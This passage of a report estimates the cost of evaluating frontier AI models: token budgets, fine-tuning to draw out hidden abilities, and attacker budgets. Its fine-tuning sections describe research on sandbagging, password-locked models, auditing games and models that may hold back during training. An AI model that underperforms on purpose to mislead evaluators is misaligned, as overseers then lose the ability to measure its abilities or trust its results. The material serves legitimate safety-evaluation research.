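The March results covered only hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, gave six models much larger budgets on five public benchmarks. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those attempts, a message after each answer told the model whether it was right.

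| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget per run, in tokens | Limit tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
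| HealthBench (hard questions) | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means models solved between one and two more tasks on average.

HealthBench, which marks answers to medical questions against criteria that doctors wrote, is the clearest case where a larger budget didn't help. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although they could have used 600 times as many. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the wider research, suggests this is because compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. A model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same budget across ten short attempts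 instead of one long one raised the share of HealthBench questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, though that gain is only useful to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is good.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because testers already allow millions of tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that limit. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. An overseer who has measured once how performance rises with tokens can save money on these benchmarks by stopping near the usual limit.

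The effect is largest in hacking tests. At the current frontier, the time horizon for an 80% success rate on AISI's cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An overseer that tested only with the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated the frontier time horizon by a factor of about seven.

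The token budget also affects how fast frontier models seem to improve. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer generations improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens on only four of the six benchmarks analysed for this.

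AISI kept the low limit because, with larger budgets, success rates on its cyber tasks became too high for it to calculate a time horizon. An evaluator who raises the budget therefore soon needs longer tasks too, and both changes increase the bill.

### How many tokens does a longer task take?

To estimate how the bill grows with task length, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. On both sets the relationship is roughly a power law:

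tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

When a task takes a person twice as long, an agent uses twice as many tokens if b is 1 and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. These figures imply a much steeper rise. From a minute to an hour, the token count grows a thousandfold while the task gets 60 times as long, so b is about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the token count grows another thousandfold, so b is about 1.9.

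The mismatch could be partly due to rounding, since words like "thousands" are loose. With b at 1, a billion tokens for a working week means about 25 million for an hour and 420,000 for a minute. Those numbers just about fit the description if "thousands" includes hundreds of thousands. With b at 0.7, the one-minute task would need more than 4 million tokens, which doesn't fit.

Missing data and measurement error are better explanations than rounding. The fit includes only tasks that some agent solved, and AISI's standard cyber runs stopped at 50 million tokens. The long tasks that enter the data are therefore those that need unusually few tokens, which flattens the line. Errors in the human times flatten it too, as errors in the horizontal variable of a fitted line tend to do. The figure for a week is also an extrapolation for most of the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)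 describes the tasks behind its original time horizons as mostly taking contractors eight hours or less.

The model re-reads its earlier steps each time it takes a new one, which may account for some of the steep rise in cost between tasks of a minute and tasks of an hour. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the run, the model has processed 55,000 tokens after 10 steps and about 5 million after 100, roughly 90 times as many. When the record reaches a set length, which McFadyen and colleagues put at 130,000 tokens, the software begins condensing it. The total then grows roughly in line with the number of steps, so re-reading can't explain a steep rise from an hour to a week.

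Two of AISI's examples involve longer tasks. The Last Ones is a simulated network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is at least 1.5 million tokens per human hour, and at 1.5 million a 40-hour week would take 60 million. In MirrorCode, Epoch AI asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At 1.5 million tokens an hour, a billion would cover about 17 working weeks, which may be more than MirrorCode demands. The cyber example therefore fits b = 1 and MirrorCode may suggest a higher b, but these are only two cases, and they involve different kinds of work.

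Another reason to treat 0.7 to 1.0 as a minimum is that it describes only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Measuring what a model can do reliably takes more than one lucky run, and AISI's 80% horizons give a rough idea of how much more. Multiplying the token budget by 20 made the horizon 7 times longer, so if the relationship is a power law, tokens grow as human time to the power 1.5. For the single model whose horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the power is about 1.7. These estimates compare two budgets at a single moment. Newer models shift the whole curve, so budgets won't necessarily need to grow this fast from year to year.

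### The price of 100 long tasks

A test of 100 tasks with five runs each requires 500 runs. At the average of $10 a run that AISI paid with its limit of 50 million tokens, the test would cost $5,000. If the limit were 20 times higher, at 1 billion tokens, and agents used the same share of it at the same price per token, each run would cost $200 and the whole test $100,000.

The $10 average depends heavily on how long agents run, and most of these runs ended early. An agent stops when it succeeds, and often when it is no longer making progress. On three of the public benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating much the same answer, and very few used up the budget. On TerminalBench, where the agent has more to do, about a third of the runs without feedback reached the budget limit. Week-long tasks will probably resemble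 TerminalBench more than exam questions.

If every run used its full billion tokens, the list price would determine the bill. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, *CFAgentBench*'s mixture of input and output costs about $4.50 per million tokens when the provider reuses no stored text, and about $1 when it reuses nearly all the input. The last column compares each total with the hypothetical $54 million training run from the first section.

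| Assumptions | Cost per run | 500 runs | Share of a $54 million training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50-million limit, AISI's average cost | $10 | $5,000 | 0.01% |
| 1-billion limit, same price and pattern of use | $200 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion tokens used, nearly all input stored | $1,000 | $500,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 billion tokens used, no stored input | $4,500 | $2.25 million | 4.2% |

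Storing text is standard practice for agents, so the bottom row is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Testing on 500 billion tokens takes 0.8% as much computation as training on 20 trillion.

Even $2.25 million is small next to what developers spend on agents for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, valued at list prices, up 62% from September. Usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day, and at that rate one researcher would use $2.25 million worth in 98 days. The tokens for a very long test are therefore a modest addition to a developer's ordinary use, but an overseer that pays list prices out of a public budget can't absorb the expense as easily.

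### Comparing the growth rates

These sums are from one point in time, and the tasks are getting longer. METR's main time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally. Its 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

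Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. It gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

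If the length of the tasks a frontier model can manage doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year. By AISI's power law, the tokens needed for each task grow between 4.3-fold (with an exponent of b = 0.7) and 8-fold (b = 1). If the price per token stays the same, the bill for a fixed number of tasks at the edge of a model's ability grows by the same factor. The cost of final training runs has grown only 2.4-fold a year, over the longer period that Cottier and colleagues studied.

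Testing therefore gains on training, and the time it needs to catch up is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth of testing ÷ yearly growth of training).

If evaluation costs grow 4.3-fold a year and training costs grow 2.4-fold, a thousandfold gap would close in about 12 years. If evaluation costs grow 8-fold a year, it would close in just under six. But if training costs grew 4.3-fold, as Anthropic's computing bill did in the first nine months of 2026, the gap would never close at the lower evaluation rate and would take about 11 years to close at the higher one. We can't infer much about the gap in 2031 from the gap in 2026 unless we know both growth rates fairly well.

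If the gap takes six years to close, a 12-hour horizon will by then have grown to roughly 900 years of work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. Nobody could time a human on a task like that, and it is hard to imagine anyone building a hundred of them. Evaluators would run out of usable tasks long before the token bill reached the cost of training. If testing costs instead rise with task length to the steeper power of 1.5, they would grow about 23-fold a year and close a thousandfold gap in about three years, when the tasks would represent about three and a half years of work. Tests that long are still conceivable, so the conclusion depends heavily on which power is right.

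ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The stable doubling time is reassuring for the cost comparison, because an error in the growth rate can move the crossing date by years, compared with months for an error in the starting level. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which could also have distorted the doubling time.

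A deeper objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks, and improving more slowly, than METR's trend would suggest. By OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The agents were therefore more successful on the longer tasks in October than they had been in March on tasks half as long, which implies a doubling time of less than seven months at that level of success. A doubling time of seven months would mean token needs growing between 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the cost of training.

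Naam's point probably matters more for forecasts of automated research than for safety tests. Many of the abilities that worry overseers, especially hacking, involve tasks that a computer can check automatically, and agents improve fastest on those. AISI's steep trend comes from this kind of task. An overseer could reasonably plan for the cost of cyber tests to grow quickly and the cost of other tests to grow more slowly.

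### What could hold the bill down

Falling prices are the most obvious offset to the growing bill. In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of running a model that reaches a given score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, made a similar estimate for the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a fixed collection of tests, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. An alternative calculation, which gives more weight to the better-measured trends and drops one outlier, gives 27-fold.

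Price falls that large would more than offset an eightfold rise in tokens, but they mostly don't help an overseer. They track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, and an overseer that has to examine the newest model can't substitute a cheaper one. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure" even as any fixed ability becomes cheap.

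The relevant price is that of the newest model's tokens, which has fallen much more slowly, by a factor of about three between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. New flagship models can also cost more than the same company's other models. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a test by the technology site VentureBeat in which each model made 15 attempts to repair a real program. The attempts cost about $89 with Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded ten times, and about $29 with Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded nine times. Fable's tokens cost twice as much as Opus's, and it used more of them.

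If the price of frontier tokens halves each year, which is a rough guess, testing costs would grow about 2.1-fold to 4-fold a year instead of 4.3-fold to 8-fold. At the low end of that range, testing costs would fall further behind training costs, and even at the high end they would take more than 13 years to close a thousandfold gap.

Forecasting could save more. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, a tester can measure the curve up to, say, 50 million tokens and extend it to a billion. AISI is working on such methods, and on what it calls minimum informative budgets, beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. A straight extension would overstate what agents can do, because *When Agents Slow Down* found a bend in the curve, but for an overseer that is safer than understating it. Extending the curve works badly for a task with no successes at small budgets, such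 as completing The Last Ones. AISI partly gets around this by dividing that task into 32 steps and recording how many an agent completes, so testers can extrapolate from partial progress.

Testers can also limit the expensive runs to a few long tasks. In the example of 100 tasks, suppose 80 are short enough for a budget of 50 million tokens and 20 need a billion. At the price without stored text, the 400 short runs cost $90,000 and the 100 long ones cost $450,000. The total is $540,000, about a quarter of the $2.25 million it would cost to give all 100 tasks the larger budget.

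The saving comes with more uncertainty. If an agent fails all 20 long tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Rerunning the same 20 tasks doesn't help much, because they may not represent other tasks of that kind. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because there were too few long tasks. More of them would narrow it, but people have to build each one, and models can't yet design the tests instead. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful.

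Evaluators already have trouble keeping up with new models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a new model some time after its release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. METR doesn't say how much of that limit comes from money, staff or tasks, so the warning isn't evidence that the cost of tokens is the obstacle.

### Expensive abilities soon become cheap

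Overseers have good reason to do the billion-token runs, even though few criminals would pay $4,500 for one attempt at a task. According to Cottier's talk, an ability that is expensive when it first appears becomes cheap soon afterwards. At the slow end of Cottier's range, a $4,500 run costs $500 a year later and about $56 the year after that. At the fast end, it costs $5 within a year. A test with a large budget today therefore shows what many people will be able to do fairly soon. An overseer that waits for the price to fall will learn about the ability at about the same time as everyone else.

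Cottier estimated in 2025 that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The examples above are consistent with that estimate, since a single billion-token round costs between $100,000 and $2.25 million and several companies release new models each year.

Large test budgets can also give a rough preview of models that don't exist yet. Ruiloba Portilla examined how far extra tokens can make up for less training. This matters for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, because the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers could get around them by using more compute to run a smaller model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

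Ruiloba Portilla describes this as an exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, meaning that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much compute to run the model.

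An overseer may therefore be able to estimate roughly how a model with ten times the training compute would perform with the usual number of tokens by giving the current model 14 to 25 times as many. In the first section's example, a test of 10 billion tokens used 0.02% of the compute of a 20-trillion-token training run. A test 25 times as large would use about 0.4%. Training the larger model would take ten times the compute of the original run, or about 2,400 times as much as the enlarged test.

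The preview is limited because it rests on comparisons between groups of different models, mostly on exam-style questions. The exchange rate also varies with the task. When Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a scientific programming test, but the smaller gained more on a customer-service test. In every period he examined, scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. A larger model may be able to do things that today's model can't do however many tokens it uses, and no amount of extra testing would reveal those abilities in advance.

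## How much does fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities add?

More tokens help a model that already makes a real attempt at a task, but they do little for one that refuses, answers in a form the marking software can't read, or has learned to do badly when tested. Testers can often get past these obstacles by training the model a little further. For the hypothetical $54 million model, this costs from a few hundred dollars to about a third of the price of pretraining. The cost depends mainly on whether the model learns from examples or from its own attempts, and on how long those attempts are.

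### Why prompting can understate an ability

Refusals are the simplest case of a hidden ability. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and change its parameters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to make better use of the web, and the copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

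A model can also lose marks for its formatting, which testers can correct without any training. In the tests behind *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two models occasionally gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, so the testers used another language model to extract the intended answer before marking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting a stray dollar sign so that it wouldn't lower the score. On several tests, Beam's developers also counted refusals separately from wrong answers, which helps show where a low score reflects unwillingness to answer.

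Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot because the answers can look like honest mistakes. A developer could train a model to sandbag in order to deceive an evaluator. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that it could also happen by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it.

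*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask for a translation from French but can't include a French dictionary. Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, however many testers try, because a single working prompt would prove that the ability is present. Fine-tuning gives better evidence of absence because it changes the model's parameters and doesn't rely on finding the right words.

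### What the training costs

In supervised fine-tuning, testers give the model worked examples of a task and adjust its parameters to make those answers more likely. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens costs about 0.0005% as much as training, as worked out earlier, or about $270 for the model that cost $54 million to train. Many tests need less. Greenblatt and colleagues used 512 examples in several of their experiments. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and the model went through them 20 times, it would process about 10 million tokens, which would cost about $27 in computing.

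Good examples are scarce when few people can do the task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, can do without them, though someone still has to build the practice tasks and a way of grading them. Generating a token and learning from it takes 8N FLOP in total, against 6N for a token of pretraining. With 100,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the model generates 10 billion tokens, and the share of pretraining compute is

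(8 × 10 billion) ÷ (6 × 20 trillion) ≈ 0.07%.

If the tasks are long enough to need 10 million tokens per attempt, the total rises to a trillion tokens and the share rises to about 7%.

The share of dollars is higher because reinforcement learning has lower utilisation. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, with 25% utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5% for reinforcement learning, so each operation in reinforcement learning costs five times as much.

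| Training | Share of pretraining compute | Cost | Share of $54 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, 100 million tokens | 0.0005% | $270 | 0.0005% |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens | 0.07% | $180,000 | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 attempts of 10 million tokens | 7% | $18 million | 33% |

The $18 million figure is very uncertain. It would be $4.5 million at Denain and Wu's highest figure for utilisation, 20%, and $90 million at their lowest, 1%, which is more than the pretraining run cost. The compute could also be several times lower if the software stores the text that an agent re-reads and the model is trained on it only once.

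Testers also rarely find the best settings on their first try. Ten runs of supervised fine-tuning would still cost less than $3,000. Ten runs of reinforcement learning with the shorter attempts would cost $1.8 million, or about 3% of the price of pretraining.

### Recovering abilities that are already there

Supervised fine-tuning needs little data when the model already has the ability. To measure how little, Greenblatt and colleagues made models with known hidden abilities. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

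On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Fault-finding also improved after a few examples but never reached the level the model showed when given the password.

Poor examples did more harm than a shortage of good ones. When the examples came from a weaker model, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

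With a grader but no good examples, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and fault-finding. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct solutions to reward. If no attempt succeeds, an overseer learns nothing, however many attempts it pays for. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model might also hold back during the training itself.

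Taylor and colleagues, a team from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested the same idea in a contest between two groups. The first group trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two of which secretly underperformed. The second group spent 160 person-hours trying to find those two without training the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly.

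Fine-tuning on one correct example fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. The second group still scored badly because the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove sandbagging. This is less of a problem for an overseer, who mainly needs to know what the model can do and can find that out without settling why the first score was low.

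The example did have to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Examples from other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the model to stop refusing. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one kind of locked problem unlocked other kinds, even some with different passwords, but that training on problems outside the locked set did little.

An overseer testing whether a model can help with weapons may therefore need an expert to write correct answers to dangerous questions. The expert's time is likely to cost more than the computing, and so is the testers' time. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 240 hours of testing in the contest come to $24,000, about 90 times the cost of the supervised run in the table.

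Studies from 2026 have looked for ways to draw out hidden abilities without fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that changes one component of a model's internal activity to match an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. A component identified using school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so an overseer might not have to write dangerous examples. However, the component differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which an overseer usually wouldn't know.

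*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also intervenes inside the model, on selected parts of the attention mechanism, and uses 400 exam questions for supervision and tuning. It describes supervised fine-tuning as still the most widely used method.

Researchers deliberately hid the abilities in nearly all of these experiments, and a password may be much easier to get around than whatever might hide an ability in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested this with very small models. Models that learned the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it later. Four times $270 is still negligible, so the bigger cost concern is a hidden ability that no affordable number of examples would recover.

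### Teaching a model something new

Fine-tuning a model to recover a hidden ability costs little because the original training already produced that ability. People who misuse a model may also try to add new abilities, and there is no obvious point at which they would stop.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much such additions were worth. They ran no experiments of their own. They took published results and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

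gain = C′ ÷ C,

where C is the compute used to train the original model and C′ is the compute needed to match the improved model by ordinary training alone. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

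| What the fine-tuning taught | Share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | about 0.01% | over 13 on a question-answering test |
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | about 0.3% | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests |
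| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tests |
| Science and mathematics, from cleaned data | about 10% | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics |

Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. These gains apply to particular tests and don't mean that the model improved as much overall. The cost estimates exclude labour, and some of the techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

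The table is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning can add now. The models in it had received little post-training, while current models can already follow instructions and use a browser. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is better evidence of how much an attacker could still add.

Before releasing the model, Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst that a capable attacker could do with it. They assumed this attacker had strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is the hypothetical attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount on the study. The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to train one copy of the model for biology and another for hacking.

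The biology copy improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and made better use of the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it did worse than OpenAI's o3 on three of the company's four biology tests. The hacking copy improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it failed every unaided attempt to break into a simulated network. Supervised fine-tuning and other methods added at most four percentage points. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, and these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

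Hacking improved so little partly because the original model never refused hacking tasks. It failed mostly by wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too early, problems that are not specific to hacking. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might gain more by returning to pretraining.

The imagined attacker's budget is large compared with the cost of training gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Spending $1 million on fine-tuning would be 24% of that, and spending $5 million would exceed it. But gpt-oss-120b is cheap to train because it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. $1 million is less than 2% of the cost of the hypothetical $54 million run and 0.02% of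 what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024.

The same budget also buys less training on a larger model, which limits attackers as well as overseers. At 5% utilisation, a million dollars of reinforcement learning covers about 56 billion tokens on the hypothetical model and roughly 40 times as many on gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b with three other open-weight models but didn't have the capacity to fine-tune those too, so it probably underestimated their abilities. An overseer that wanted to measure fairly how much danger gpt-oss-120b added would have had to pay to fine-tune four models instead of one.

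Each fine-tuned copy also needs new tests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety questions, and that automated judges score such answers unreliably. A low score after fine-tuning may only mean that the training damaged the model.

### Whose effort should an overseer match?

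The cost of this fine-tuning depends largely on which attacker an overseer has in mind, and developers' policies give little guidance on this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The start-up Magic describes a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. For hacking, Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" without giving a budget, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", but nobody can check whether it meets that aim without knowing which actors it means.

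| Attacker | Budget | Share of a $54 million training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One security professional with a few weeks (a category from the research organisation RAND) | up to $10,000 | 0.02% |
| Talented undergraduate with three months (Magic) | $1 million in computing | 1.9% |
| Skilled attacker with strong training software (OpenAI's study) | $1 million to $10 million in computing | 1.9% to 19% |

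A modest effort to draw out hidden abilities is easiest to defend for a closed model, because most misusers can't change its parameters unless they steal them or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. They can only look for prompts that get around its refusals. Testers can approximate the most that misusers could get from such prompts by examining a copy that no longer refuses, as OpenAI did with o3. According to Google DeepMind's policy, the people who would gain most from help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

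Open-weight models need much more effort, because a developer can't recall one after release. Anyone who downloads it can keep training it for years, with better methods and cheaper chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a "necessary step" before such a release.

Even a seven-figure budget doesn't cover every possibility. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and asked the company to state its assumptions about an attacker's computing, skills and data. The review didn't cover anyone with more resources than that attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

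States are even harder to match, because the policies that mention them give no figure to aim for. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. More money may not settle such a question. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment was likely to change this soon.

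The developer has the most resources, and its next round of post-training may add abilities that no outsider could have drawn out beforehand. An overseer that tried to anticipate them by training the model equally hard would repeat the developer's research. OpenAI's hacking result suggests that narrower training is a poor substitute, because most of the model's failures were in general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which developers are trying to improve anyway.

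Testing the model again after each round is cheaper. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protections at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. For a closed model, a buffer and repeated tests probably make more sense than a very large fine-tuning budget. A buffer also helps with open-weight models, but only tests done before release can prevent it, so a budget of a million dollars or more is easier to justify.

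### Weights or a fine-tuning service

An overseer that wants to fine-tune a model itself needs a copy of the model's parameters, usually called its weights, and enough chips to hold them during training. The compressed version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released can run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. But standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each of its 117 billion parameters, or 1.9 terabytes in total, which would fill at least 24 such chips. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 200. Renting 200 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $9,600 a day, which a national institute can afford.

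A lighter method called LoRA reduces the memory needed by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones. It still requires the weights, which the developer of a closed model has strong reasons to keep in its own data centre.

Alternatively, the developer could do the training to the overseer's instructions. An ordinary commercial fine-tuning service is unlikely to be enough, since it may reject the dangerous examples that the test requires. The overseer would need to supply its own examples, tasks and grading, have the model's refusals switched off, choose the settings, and use the fine-tuned copy directly. For long reinforcement learning runs, it would also need the developer's training software and many chips. If the developer paid for them, the overseer would avoid a bill that could reach $18 million or more.

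OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b gave outsiders part of this. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR saw an early draft, details of the training data and some test transcripts, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and reported adopting nine of METR's. OpenAI did all the training, but SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests on a fine-tuned copy.

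An overseer in this position has to trust that the developer tried hard, even though the developer may prefer a low score. As a partial check, the overseer could give the developer a password-locked model, in which the overseer has hidden an ability, and see whether the developer's fine-tuning recovers it. This would reveal a faulty method at little cost, but a developer that recognised the check could still try less hard on its own model.

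## How much computing does interpretability research need?

Fine-tuning can bring out a model's abilities, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer or show whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Researchers hope to answer such questions by studying the model's internals. Anthropic argues that this kind of transparency lets people check whether a model is aligned with human values. The computing can cost anything from a few dollars to more than a pretraining run, depending on the method and how much of the model researchers try to cover.

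When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, as input to the next layer. The length of the list is the layer's width, d. To estimate the methods' cost, suppose that the hypothetical $54 million, 200-billion-parameter model has 100 layers, each with a width of 13,000. GPT-3 had roughly these proportions.

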